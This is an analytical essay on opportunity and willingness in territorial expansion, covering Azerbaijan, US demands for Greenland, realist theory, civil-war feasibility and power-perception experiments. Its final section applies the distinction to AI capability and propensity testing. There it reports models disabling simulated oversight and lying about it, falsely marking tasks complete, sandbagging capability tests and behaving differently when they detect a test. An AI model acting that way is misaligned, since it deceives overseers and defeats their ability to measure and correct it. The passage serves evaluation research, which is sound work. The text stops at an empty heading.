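Azerbaijan spent about 3.5 times as much on its military as Armenia did. The two countries spent similar shares of GDP, so nearly all of the gap came from Azerbaijan's larger economy, which was about 3.2 times the size of Armenia's by these figures. *Military Expenditures and the Economy* (Avetisyan 2021) gives nearly equal GDP per person for 2019, $4,791 in Azerbaijan and $4,623 in Armenia, so Azerbaijan was stronger mainly because it had more people. The spending gap is good evidence of Azerbaijan's opportunity to expand but weak evidence that it was more willing to fight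 than Armenia.

The gap in arms imports is better evidence of preparation than the gap in budgets, because it is over twice as large. Russia supplied 60 percent of Azerbaijan's major arms in 2011–20 and 94 percent of Armenia's. Israel supplied another 27 percent of Azerbaijan's, including drones that some analysts consider important to its victory. Turkey supplied only 2.9 percent, but this included armed drones that arrived shortly before the war and attracted worldwide attention. The volume of imports can therefore understate how much a few new weapons add to a state's opportunity.

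*Arms Supplies to Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Nazaretyan 2021) describes a four-day war in April 2016 as the most significant of the many clashes between the countries' two full-scale wars. Azerbaijan gained only a little ground in it. In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan fought for six weeks, retook much of the territory it had lost and agreed to a ceasefire that brought in Russian peacekeepers. SIPRI puts the deaths in the 2020 war at about 5,700.

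In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day. More than 100,000 ethnic Armenians, nearly the whole population, then fled. Before the attack, Armenian troops had given up the surrounding districts and a blockade had weakened the region. Armenia's army stayed out of the fighting, and Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine, did not use its peacekeepers to stop the attack. Azerbaijan's opportunity had therefore grown since 2020, even leaving aside any change in its own army.

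Azerbaijan's claim, the land it claimed and that land's legal status were the same in 2020 as in the years after 1994. Ilham Aliyev had also been president since 2003. A new aim is therefore unlikely to explain the 2020 attack.

A rise in willingness is harder to rule out. Border clashes in July 2020 killed an Azerbaijani general, and crowds in Baku demanded war. SIPRI suggests that military superiority may have "lowered the threshold" for choosing force. If so, capability affected willingness as well as opportunity. The comparison cannot separate these effects because weapons, public anger and Turkish support all increased before the war.

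Military spending also remained high after Azerbaijan achieved its aim. SIPRI's *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026) puts it at 6.5 percent of GDP in Azerbaijan and 6.1 percent in Armenia. Azerbaijan may fear a war of revenge or want something more from Armenia, but the spending figure alone cannot show which.

### American demands for Greenland

American strength changed little between 2019 and 2026, but the US government's stated aims for Greenland changed several times. Greenland is a self-governing territory within the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO ally of the United States.

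According to ABC News' *A timeline of US President Donald Trump's interest in Greenland* (2026), Trump expressed interest in buying Greenland in August 2019 but said it was "not No. 1 on the burner". In December 2024, weeks before returning to office, he called American ownership and control "an absolute necessity". He refused to rule out force in January 2025, and a year later the White House said using the military was "always an option".

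Trump then dropped the threat. On 21 January 2026, he told an audience at Davos that the United States would be "unstoppable" if it used force, "but I won't do that" (Moran 2026, *Bluster, tariffs, and a quiet retreat*). He still wanted immediate negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for the US Congress. Soon afterwards he withdrew the tariffs he had announced and spoke of a "framework" for a deal.

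The United States did less than Trump had demanded. It appointed an envoy who spoke of making Greenland part of the United States, and it threatened allies with tariffs, but it did not invade. On 22 September 2026 Trump signed a security agreement with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland. The treaty reaffirms the Kingdom of Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity. It lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik and establish defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. The details of any further base require mutual agreement.

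The treaty also gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investments (Percival, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, 2026). Countries outside NATO need the consent of all three governments to set up military facilities in Greenland, and the arrangement has no expiry date. Greenland's parliament approved the agreement in early November (ABC News, *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US*, 2026), and Denmark's parliament ratified it unanimously on 19 November (Jacobsen and Little, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*, 2026).

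In early December 2026, Greenland is still part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and the United States has wider military rights there. On 26 November, Trump said "we got Greenland". *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim* (Percival, 2026) reports that Danish officials called this inaccurate. The journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) quotes Trump as claiming "complete and total control of Greenland" in a speech on 4 December. A researcher who coded these speeches as outcomes would record an annexation that has not happened.

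The agreement still counts as a small expansion, because it gives Washington some control over which foreign forces and investors Greenland can admit.

American willingness to expand in Greenland varied by route. Trump was eager to buy the island, but its prime minister had said it would never be for sale, so the United States had no opportunity to buy it. The United States could probably have invaded, but from 21 January Trump said he would not order an invasion. A treaty on bases was available and acceptable to him, and he took that route.

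Growing capability does not explain the changes in Trump's demands for Greenland. According to SIPRI, American military spending was only 11 percent higher in 2025 than in 2016, after inflation, and it fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because of a sharp drop in military aid to other countries. Denmark's spending more than tripled over the decade. American spending fell from roughly 195 times Denmark's to 64 times, while American demands became more aggressive. The United States was far stronger throughout, so the narrower gap probably made little difference to whether it could take Greenland.

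The president and the target, Greenland, were the same in 2019 as in 2025 and 2026, and American strength was nearly the same, but the political situation had changed. Talk of a takeover intensified again in January 2026, just after American forces had removed Venezuela's president, and that success may have made force seem easier. European governments then sent troops to Greenland, and Denmark's prime minister warned that an American attack would end NATO.

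We also can't tell how serious the threat of force was, because Trump could have made the same speeches whether he was seriously considering an invasion or only bargaining. His statement of 21 January is modest evidence of unwillingness, since he could easily have reversed it.

### Choosing cases by outcome

The four cases in the table illustrate the framework but don't test it. None is clearly a counterexample, such as a state that expanded without opportunity, but anyone choosing examples to explain the table would tend to leave counterexamples out.

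The outcome a researcher starts from also affects which cause looks important. Maass finds that profitability largely explains US annexations. A researcher who studied only those cases could conclude that strong states take any territory worth having. The importance of domestic costs becomes clear only in the cases where the United States declined to annex territory.

A study of refusals alone would mislead in the other direction. Suppose a government considers annexing 40 territories and faces racist opposition at home to annexing 30 of them. It annexes 15 of those 30 and 8 of the other 10. Of the 17 refusals, 15 involved racist opposition, so a researcher who looked only at refusals would find it in 88 percent of them and might think it nearly always decisive. But the government annexed half of the territories that met such opposition, compared with 80 percent of the rest. Opposition mattered,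 but much less than that researcher might conclude. Maass avoids this mistake by including both annexations and refusals, and he finds domestic objections in many of the annexations too.

Maass's method has a different limit. His cases are debates about annexation, so they leave out territories that no American leader thought of taking. If a state could take 50 territories, debates 20 and annexes 10, it annexes half of those it debates but only a fifth of those it could take. Studying only the debated cases therefore makes opportunity seem more likely to lead to annexation than it is.

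All 23 cases also come from one country, so they cannot show how much democracy mattered. Kenneth Schultz points out in the roundtable that Hitler and Stalin also annexed some conquered lands and ruled others indirectly, partly for nationalist reasons. Joseph Parent adds that tsarist Russia annexed foreign peoples for centuries but slowed down before the United States did. These examples suggest that xenophobia can limit annexation even in states that are not democracies. Testing that would require comparing democracies and dictatorships that had similar opportunities to expand, including opportunities that neither took.

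A study's end date can also affect its conclusions. A researcher who finished a study of Azerbaijan in 2019 would have recorded 25 years in which a state with a strong claim and a growing army recovered almost no territory. The researcher might have taken this as evidence that Azerbaijan's leaders were unwilling to fight a major war, but they fought one in 2020.

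## Whether growing capability creates the will to expand

Azerbaijan's army was much stronger in 2020 than in 1994, and that strength may also have made its leaders more willing to fight. If states usually behave this way, opportunity and willingness are still distinct, but greater opportunity helps to produce willingness. This is probably the strongest challenge to the framework. A critic can accept both definitions and still argue that any state that becomes strong enough will eventually become willing, so a forecaster needs to watch only its strength.

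### The realist claim

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, have long argued roughly that growing capability creates the will to expand. Robert Gilpin wrote in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state whose power grows "will be tempted to try to increase its control over its environment". John Mearsheimer argues that even a government that wants only to survive should take more power when it safely can, because "the best guarantee of survival is to be a hegemon".

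Pomeroy (2021) points out in *The Psychology of Power* that realists rely on two causes, leaders' lust for power and a distribution of power that constrains and enables states. These resemble willingness and opportunity. But realists who treat the lust as part of human nature, and so common to all leaders, have to explain differences between states by their power.

The claim that states expand when they can could mean that every state always wants to expand but most are too weak. Willingness would then be a necessary condition that every state meets, and growing capability would not create it. The claim could also mean that leaders become readier to expand as their state grows stronger, in which case willingness would depend on opportunity. Strong states would expand in either case, so the difference should show up in weak states. If the will to expand were constant, their private records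 would contain many frustrated plans for expansion.

National wealth alone is not enough to make a state expand. The United States had one of the world's largest economies by the 1880s but took little territory overseas until the late 1890s. Fareed Zakaria argues in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that the federal government was too weak to turn the country's wealth into usable power. A realist can count this as a lack of opportunity. The Senate's refusal to annex the Dominican Republic in 1870 is harder to explain that way, because the Dominican president had already agreed to annexation.

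### What dependence does to the risk

The earlier formula multiplied the probability of opportunity, *o*, by the probability of willingness, *w*. If willingness changes with opportunity, *w* becomes a function of *o*:

P = o × w(o)

The product rule of calculus gives the effect of a small increase in opportunity:

dP/do = w(o) + o × w′(o)

The term w(o) is the effect of giving more opportunity to leaders who are as willing to expand as before. The other term contains w′(o), the rate at which willingness changes as opportunity grows. If willingness is constant, w′(o) is zero and that term disappears.

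Suppose a state's opportunity rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its willingness starts at 0.1.

| Willingness | Probability of expansion before | Probability of expansion after |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Rises to 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Falls to 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When willingness rises from 0.1 to 0.4 as capability grows, the probability of expansion increases by 0.30. If willingness had stayed at 0.1, the increase would have been only 0.06, so four-fifths of it depends on leaders becoming more willing to expand. A study that held willingness constant would miss that part and greatly underestimate the danger of growing capability.

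If willingness rises in a straight line between those two points, it is always half of opportunity. Then P = o²/2 and dP/do = o, so a small increase in opportunity adds four times as much risk at o = 0.8 as at o = 0.2.

More opportunity adds no risk if willingness falls fast enough. In the last row of the table, opportunity quadruples while willingness falls to a quarter of its old value, so risk stays the same. A smaller fall in willingness would slow the rise in risk without stopping it. The realist challenge therefore depends on whether w′(o) is positive and how large it is.

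### Rebellion wherever it is feasible

The economists Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner make a similar argument about civil war in *Beyond greed and grievance* (2009). They propose the "feasibility hypothesis", that "where a rebellion is feasible it will occur". This is a variant of what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called the Machiavelli Theorem, that no profitable opportunity for violence goes unused.

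The hypothesis does not specify a motive for rebellion. Rebellion is so expensive and dangerous that hardly anyone can attempt it. By one estimate, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka spent $200 million to $350 million a year, equal to at least a fifth of the output of the region they controlled. Where it is possible to raise that much money and survive the army, some organisation will eventually rebel, and it may be political, religious or criminal.

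Collier and colleagues tested this with 1,063 observations from 172 countries between 1965 and 2004. Each observation covered one country for five years, and civil war broke out in 71 of these five-year periods. A country with average characteristics had a 4.6 percent risk of civil war over five years.

"Beyond Greed and Grievance: Feasibility and Civil War" focuses on three features that it treats as affecting feasibility more than motive. The first is the protection that France gave many of its former African colonies until 1999, which made rebellion there more dangerous. The second is the share of young men in the population, because they supply most recruits. The third is mountains, where rebels can hide. The paper compares two imaginary countries that are average in every other way. The country with French protection, half the usual share of young men and no mountains has a 0.6 percent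 risk of civil war. The country without French protection, with twice the usual share of young men and as many mountains as Nepal, has a 32.9 percent risk.

A second comparison also varies population and exports. A single country of 50 million people where rebellion is difficult has a 0.3 percent risk of war. Collier and colleagues put the risk of at least one war at 99.8 percent for five countries of 10 million each where rebellion is easy.

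The 99.8 percent appears to be a mistake. Each of the five countries has an estimated risk of 28.5 percent. If the risks are independent, the probability that all five stay at peace is 0.715⁵, or about 0.19, so the risk of at least one war is about 81 percent. Subtracting 0.285⁵ from 1, instead of 0.715⁵, gives the published figure.

An 81 percent risk is still very high, but it combines five chances for a war to start. Each country separately has a better than two-thirds chance of five years of peace, even though rebellion there is easy, so these odds do not show that a feasible rebellion will occur.

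In the main model, the estimated effects of young men and mountains are also not statistically significant at the usual thresholds, with p-values of 0.12 and 0.14, though the effect of young men is significant in several of the alternative versions.

The two imaginary countries also have average motives for rebellion. If war requires opportunity and willingness, and willingness is the same in both, then opportunity has to account for the whole difference between them. The comparison shows that feasibility matters a great deal, but not what would happen where nobody wanted to rebel.

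Oil shows how hard the two conditions are to separate. Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, argues that oil producers have more civil wars probably because their governments are weak for their level of income and because oil makes control of the state or a region a tempting "prize". Weak government gives rebels an opportunity, and the prize gives them a motive. Collier and colleagues found no separate effect of fuel exports once they controlled for primary commodities in general, but they accept that commodities could also contribute to civil war through finance, greed or grievance.

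The parallel with states is weakest in the number of possible actors. A country of many millions contains many potential rebels. If there are 1,000 potential rebel groups and each independently has a 0.005 probability of being willing to rebel, the probability that at least one is willing is more than 99 percent. A state has only one government. A weak territory with six strong neighbours is more like the rebellion case, since if each neighbour independently has a 0.1 probability of being willing to seize it, the probability that at least one is willing is 47 percent. The feasibility hypothesis may therefore be better at predicting which territories someone will take than which states will take territory.

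### A changed price or a changed want

In an earlier example, a government valued a province at 10 but expected to lose 20 by seizing it. If a larger army reduces the expected loss to 8, the government becomes willing to attack, even though it still values the province at 10. It would also become willing if it still expected to lose 20 but came to value the province at 25.

Willingness depends partly on expected losses, which capability usually reduces, so opportunity and willingness are partly dependent by definition. A stronger state may attack because it expects to lose less or because its aims have changed, and the attack looks the same in both cases. A realist who shows that stronger states are more willing to expand has therefore not yet shown that strength makes them want more.

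If growing capability has only made expansion easier, we would expect a government to pursue claims it already had, as Azerbaijan did, and to stop if expansion becomes harder again. If the government has come to want more, we would expect it to make new claims or accept losses that it used to refuse. Neither sign is conclusive, because a government may have kept quiet about what it wanted while it was weak.

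### Cheaper reach

Much of the evidence that stronger states do more abroad concerns the cost of sending forces. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz and Fariss 2013) examined how far states sent their forces, using yearly data for the whole international system from 1870 to 1936 and all militarized disputes from 1870 to 2000. States sent forces more often and further from home as they grew wealthier or as the cost of doing so fell.

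This does not prove wider aims. In their analysis of disputes, Markowitz and Fariss record which state sent its forces furthest, not which one started the dispute or wanted something new. If China started a dispute with American aircraft carriers near Taiwan, the data would list the United States as the state projecting power. A state may also send ships across an ocean to defend an old ally.

States with long military reach can even be less interested in land. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, found that states that depended less on income from land, such as oil revenue, were less likely to fight over territory but more likely to build long-range forces and send them further away. Markowitz and colleagues think such states care more about access to distant markets. Seeking that access could still lead to expansion in the sense used here, if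 a state secures its markets by controlling another government's foreign affairs, but it is a poor sign that the state wants territory.

Navies can make a government more willing to get involved abroad over minor interests, but also less willing to stay. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) link sea power to a higher risk that a state will start disputes, and argue that navies let leaders intervene in distant places where their interests are peripheral. A government that might never have marched an army overland for such an interest will send a ship that is already nearby. They add that navies also make it easier to reconsider a commitment when the interests at stake don't justify the risk.

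### More to protect

Expansion can also create new aims by giving a state more to defend. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 partly to protect the Suez Canal, its short sea route to India. British governments had little reason to care about the upper Nile before they held Egypt. In the 1890s Britain fought its way up the river into Sudan, partly because whoever controlled the upper Nile might threaten Egypt.

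Historians disagree about how much these motives mattered compared with money and prestige. If they did matter, Britain's aim of keeping India stayed the same, but more places came to seem necessary for it. In that case, new territory produced the new aims, and capability contributed only by making the earlier conquests possible. A state that grows richer without taking territory has no new borders to worry about, though it may acquire overseas trade and investments that it wants to protect.

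Leaders can also exaggerate threats to justify goals they have already chosen. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that power gives the United States "the opportunity to adopt expansive foreign policy goals", mainly an active military role abroad, and that its leaders then inflate dangers to win support. If so, their warnings are poor evidence that power has made them afraid.

### The sense of power

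Caleb Pomeroy, a political scientist, argues that power makes people more afraid. Most theories of international politics imply that a stronger state should feel safer and so have less reason to attack. Pomeroy draws on psychological research suggesting that powerful people rely more on gut feelings and stereotypes and pay less attention to others. From this, Pomeroy expects people who feel that their state is powerful to see more threats.

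In the supplementary appendix for *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2024) describes an experiment with 880 adults in Beijing in July 2021. Participants imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months and had a 10 percent chance of eventually using it against their country. A random half learned that their country was much more powerful and that a strike had a 90 percent chance of stopping the neighbour's nuclear programme. The others learned that the two countries were similar in power and that a strike had a 10 percent chance of success.

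Everyone faced the same danger, but people leading the stronger country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale up to 10. Their support for a strike was 0.26 points higher. Both differences are small but statistically significant.

In May 2024 Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 American adults. It also included a group who led a country much weaker than its neighbour, with a 5 percent chance of a successful strike. The table compares people who led the stronger country with those who led the weaker one.

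| Statement or question | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7-point | +0.24 |
| Nearby countries will soon build nuclear weapons too | 7-point | +0.15 |
| Risky action now is better than possible losses later | 7-point | +0.96 |
| Support for attacking the nuclear sites | 10-point | +1.21 |

The large increase in support for an attack is mostly what we would expect from the strike's higher chance of success alone. A strike with a 90 percent chance of success reduces the 10 percent risk of nuclear attack by 9 percentage points, whereas a strike with a 5 percent chance reduces it by half a point. A calm leader would find the more reliable strike more attractive without becoming more afraid.

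The 0.24-point increase in perceived aggressive intentions is modest, but it is better evidence of changed judgement, because a respondent's own strength does not directly indicate what the neighbour wants. People leading a weaker country barely differed from people leading an equal one.

Pomeroy attributes the effect of power on perceived intentions to intuitive thinking, which the survey measured through acceptance of risk, a sense of urgency and confidence in one's own assessment. Power had no significant effect after controlling for these measures. But someone with a 90 percent chance of success has good reason to accept the risk of acting now, so accepting it could reflect careful thinking as easily as a gut feeling.

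The Beijing data fit this explanation less well than Pomeroy suggests. If powerful people rely more on what they already believe, expecting hostility from other countries should raise their sense of threat more than it raises other people's. In the regression table, the coefficient for that belief is −3.03 when the two countries are equal and −1.08 when the respondent's country is stronger. So power made the belief matter less, and the belief went with seeing less threat. The negative signs may mean that higher scores stood for disagreement, but then power increased fear mainly among people who did not expect hostility, which doesn't fit the explanation either.

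In a separate experiment in August 2023, Pomeroy tested the effect of intuition more directly by asking 984 Americans about China and telling a randomly chosen group to answer within 20 seconds. The hurried group was more likely to see China as a serious threat and to think it had aggressive intentions. This supports the claim that quick thinking increases fear, but the evidence that power causes quick thinking still comes from the nuclear experiments.

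Pomeroy also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite. Those who thought Russia's power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. These respondents are closer to real decisions, but their beliefs were not randomly assigned, so something else could explain the link. For example, a person who trusts official Russian accounts might believe both that Russia is strong and that its enemies surround it.

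Other experiments have produced conflicting results. David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero also randomly assigned information about military strength and found that people on the stronger side perceived less threat. *Evolution, Sex and Narcissism* (2024), a critique of Pomeroy's related work on public support for force, raised other possible explanations and called for more research on gender and emotion. Pomeroy maintained in a reply, *The Sense of Power and Foreign Policy Hawkishness* (2024), that a sense of state power makes people more hawkish and a sense of weakness makes them more dovish.

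Pomeroy (2025), in *With Great Power Comes Great Insecurity*, calls the findings "unambiguous" and advises leaders of strong countries to reason as if they ran weak ones. That seems too confident given the small effects and the conflicting experiments. Fear also doesn't necessarily lead to expansion, since a raid on a nuclear site doesn't change borders and a frightened government may prefer gaining an ally to taking territory. The experiments give some reason to think that power affects judgement as well as how hard it is to expand, but they provide no direct evidence that it makes anyone want more land.

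### When the will comes first

Willingness can also create capability, because governments choose how much of their wealth to spend on forces. In *Power, proximity, and democracy*, Markowitz and Fariss (2018) ask why only some powerful states build forces that can operate far from home. They measured how competitive each state's surroundings were, based on other states' locations, the size of their economies and how compatible their interests were with its own. States in more competitive surroundings kept more naval tonnage.

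For about 25 years, several states had great economic power but only the United States had great military power. Markowitz and Fariss explain this by arguing that wealthy states with few rivals saw little need for long-range forces. Markowitz's dissertation, *When and Why States Project Power* (2014), similarly concludes that a state's type and the compatibility of its interests with those of other powers affect whether it turns wealth into such forces. A forecaster who treats a growing economy as a growing opportunity to expand therefore assumes that the government will choose to build these forces.

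If willing governments arm themselves, a comparison between states can make capability seem to create willingness when it doesn't. Suppose every government's willingness is fixed. Half have a willingness of 0.4 and arm until their opportunity is 0.8. The other half have a willingness of 0.1, don't arm, and have an opportunity of 0.2. The armed states expand with a probability of 0.32 and the others with a probability of 0.02, the same as in the earlier example where willingness grew. But if one of the unarmed states gained an opportunity of 0.8, its probability of expanding would rise only to 0.08, because its willingness would still be 0.1.

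To tell these explanations apart, researchers need an increase in opportunity that the government did not choose.

### What a state makes and what it takes

In 2007 Arctic sea ice shrank far more than in any earlier year on record, which made seabed oil and gas easier to reach. In *Perils of Plenty*, Markowitz (2020) uses this as a natural experiment because it affected all five Arctic coastal states at once: Russia, Norway, Denmark, Canada and the United States. Markowitz compares their Arctic bases, icebreakers, ice-hardened warships and military activity before and after 2007.

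Markowitz theorizes that what a state produces influences what it wants to seize. A government that depends on oil and gas revenue gains a lot from controlling more oil and gas, while one that depends on taxes from factories and services gains less from territory and more from trade. The effect should be stronger in autocracies, because a small ruling group can more easily control income from natural resources.

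Markowitz found that the United States invested far less in its Arctic bases and icebreakers than the other Arctic states. If capability determined what states want, it should have sent the most force to the region. Russia invested the most, and Norway also built up its forces considerably. Canada's leaders promised billions for ships and bases but were slow to follow through. *Perils of Plenty* also challenges the common view that states short of resources are the most eager to seize them.

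Markowitz compares Norway and Denmark to isolate the effect of income. The two countries are very similar, but Norway became dependent on North Sea oil and Denmark did not. Norway later invested much more in defending its Arctic claims. Markowitz treats Denmark as having found no oil, although it has produced some from the North Sea since 1972, so the difference is one of degree.

Norway and Denmark also differ in ways unrelated to oil. Norway borders Russia in the Arctic, so fear of Russia could explain its buildup. Denmark's Arctic territory is Greenland, thousands of kilometres from Copenhagen. Oil also gave Norway's government more money to spend on ships, so it may have increased opportunity as well as willingness, much as Fearon argues it does in civil wars.

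Even so, the American case is useful evidence against the claim that capability is enough to create the will to expand. The melting ice gave the United States, the strongest of the five states, a new opportunity, but for years its government showed little interest in using force to exploit it.

The theory also explains how willingness could fall as capability rises. A state that grows rich by manufacturing can afford a larger navy, but land then provides a smaller share of its income. If its leaders lose interest in territory quickly enough, its probability of seizing any could stay level or fall, as in the last row of the first table. By contrast, a state that grows rich from oil could become both stronger and more interested in territory.

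American demands for Greenland since 2025 fit this theory poorly. The United States still earned most of its income from goods and services, but its president wanted the island. Economic structure changes slowly, so it may help explain why most American governments showed little interest in Arctic territory, but it cannot explain why one suddenly wanted Greenland.

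## Capability and propensity in AI systems

People who study the safety of AI systems also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. A chatbot that can write a convincing scam email but almost always refuses is of little use to a scammer, and so is one that never refuses but writes emails too clumsy to fool anyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an early version of this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He divided the ways of keeping such a machine safe into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by sealing it off from the outside world or deliberately making it slower or less informed. Motivation selection shapes what it is motivated to do, for example by giving it harmless goals.

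Bostrom separates capability control from motivation selection, which changes a machine's aims. This division doesn't quite match Most and Starr's division between opportunity and willingness. Bostrom also puts incentives under capability control, such as rewards that make cooperation the machine's best choice. Most and Starr would call this a change in willingness, because a machine that cooperates only for a reward is as able to do harm as before.

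*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by breaking into computers or helping someone acquire a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether the model has the propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

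### Current definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform in specific conditions, and how competently it can perform them. It defines misalignment as a propensity to use those capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Propensity therefore means how readily a system behaves in a certain way, in given circumstances, when it is able to.

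The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave two key requirements for people to lose control of an AI system: the system must have the necessary capabilities, and it must use them. The 2026 edition adds a third, a deployment environment that gives the system the chance to use them. A model that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that the same model lacks when deployed as a customer service chatbot.

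The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a similar three-part list. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and its affordances. An affordance is a tool, permission or form of access that lets a system use a capability. The code uses the word more loosely, and its list of affordances and other sources of risk includes the number of users and the level of human oversight. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

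Bengio and colleagues count 12 AI companies that issued or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. A typical framework consists of if-then commitments, under which the company adds certain protections if a model reaches a set threshold. The thresholds mostly concern capability, so a company may have to act before anyone has seen the model misbehave.

### How the terms correspond

| State expansion | AI systems | Example in an AI system |
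|---|---|---|
| Capability, one part of opportunity | Capability | Can find and exploit a software flaw |
| The chance to interact, the other part of opportunity | Affordance | Has an internet connection and permission to run code |
| Willingness | Propensity | How often it attacks a real system when that would help it finish a task |
| Aims | Goals | What it is trying to achieve |

Capability and affordance together correspond to opportunity. A model with great hacking skill but no network connection is roughly like the United States after North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, very strong but unable to do the particular task at hand.

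Bengio and colleagues list three important features of an AI system's deployment environment: access, permissions and criticality. Access and permissions are affordances. Criticality is the importance of the surrounding systems, such as a power grid or a bank. It mostly affects how much damage a harmful act would do, so it belongs to neither opportunity nor willingness and doesn't fit this table.

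Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why goals need their own row. Researchers trained an AI agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate the game, but it had learned to reach a place instead of the coin. Both goals had produced the same behaviour during training.

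Capability and propensity are also harder to separate in practice than by definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shutdown resistance in work on "precursor capabilities", whereas Shevlane and colleagues test for it when evaluating alignment. A model needs some skill to prevent its own shutdown, so a successful attempt is evidence of both capability and propensity. Researchers who study state expansion have the same problem with military buildups, which can be evidence of both opportunity and willingness.

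Making things up is another mixed case. A model that gives a wrong date for a treaty doesn't know the date, which is a limit on capability. It has also guessed when it could have admitted that it didn't know, which is a propensity. Either more knowledge or more readiness to admit ignorance would prevent the error.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test is meant to find the best performance that anyone can get from a model. Testers may reword the instructions, give the model better tools or train it further on similar tasks. This work, called elicitation, can change the result a great deal. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

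A capability score is best read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. One success is enough to show that the model has a capability, but it may fail many times only because the testers asked in the wrong way.

Many tests give credit for partial progress, so a single score can hide which steps a model fails to reach. NIST, the American standards agency, published results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a test called ExploitBench. The results show how many tasks the model carried to each milestone on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

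METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of tasks a model can complete. Fox explains the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long human experts take to do various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent, or another level the researchers choose.

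A model's time horizon depends on the chosen reliability level. Suppose a model has even odds of completing an eight-hour task, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance, at two hours. Its time horizon is therefore eight hours at 50 percent reliability but only two hours at 80 percent.

A test also stops being informative once models can do nearly everything in it. Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). If a model completes almost all of them, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

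Bengio and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, time horizons more than triple in a year.

Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, so a model may finish an eight-hour task in much less than eight hours. They are evidence only of capability. A model that can do a day's programming for its user can probably do a lot of unwanted programming too, but its time horizon doesn't show how often it would.

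### Testing what a model tends to do

A propensity test records how often a behaviour occurs in stated conditions. Testers repeatedly put the model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. They aren't looking for the model's best or worst performance, though they may choose situations likely to reveal a problem.

Bengio and colleagues describe a test called Lazy Checklist, which gives a model unrealistic tasks and checks whether it falsely marks them as complete. In another experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done.

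A propensity figure means very little without the conditions under which it was measured. For example, a model might disable monitoring in 0.1 percent of ordinary tasks but in 20 percent of tasks with an "at all costs" instruction. Its overall rate would be about 0.12 percent if one task in a thousand had that instruction and about 2.1 percent if one in ten did, even though the model is the same. UN General Assembly votes have the same weakness as a measure of states' preferences, because a change in the agenda can change how often states vote together even if their preferences stay the same.

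If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would complete all 1,000 runs without misbehaving about 5 percent of the time. Over a million similar tasks, that rate would produce about 3,000 incidents.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes propensity research as examining how often and why systems use capabilities that undermine human control. The reason affects where the behaviour will occur next. A model that disables monitoring because it takes the words "at all costs" in its instructions literally may be harmless under other instructions, whereas one that does so because monitoring slows its work could do it in almost any setting.

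### When one test picks up the other condition

A model can fail a hacking test because it refuses to write an attack or because it doesn't know how. TechInformed reports that the American closed models compared with Kimi K3 were tested with their system-level safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. This is the right choice for measuring capability. The US and British agencies that tested Kimi K3 also reported on its behaviour, finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

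Switching off safeguards doesn't show what a model can do if it underperforms for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. A weak government that keeps quiet about a territorial claim does something similar, but it conceals what it wants rather than what it can do.

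Propensity tests can also mislead, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues say that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In one example, a reasoning model from OpenAI wrote that some tasks made no sense and might be "a clue for a policy test". A low rate of misbehaviour in a test that the model may have detected is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

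### Removing a capability

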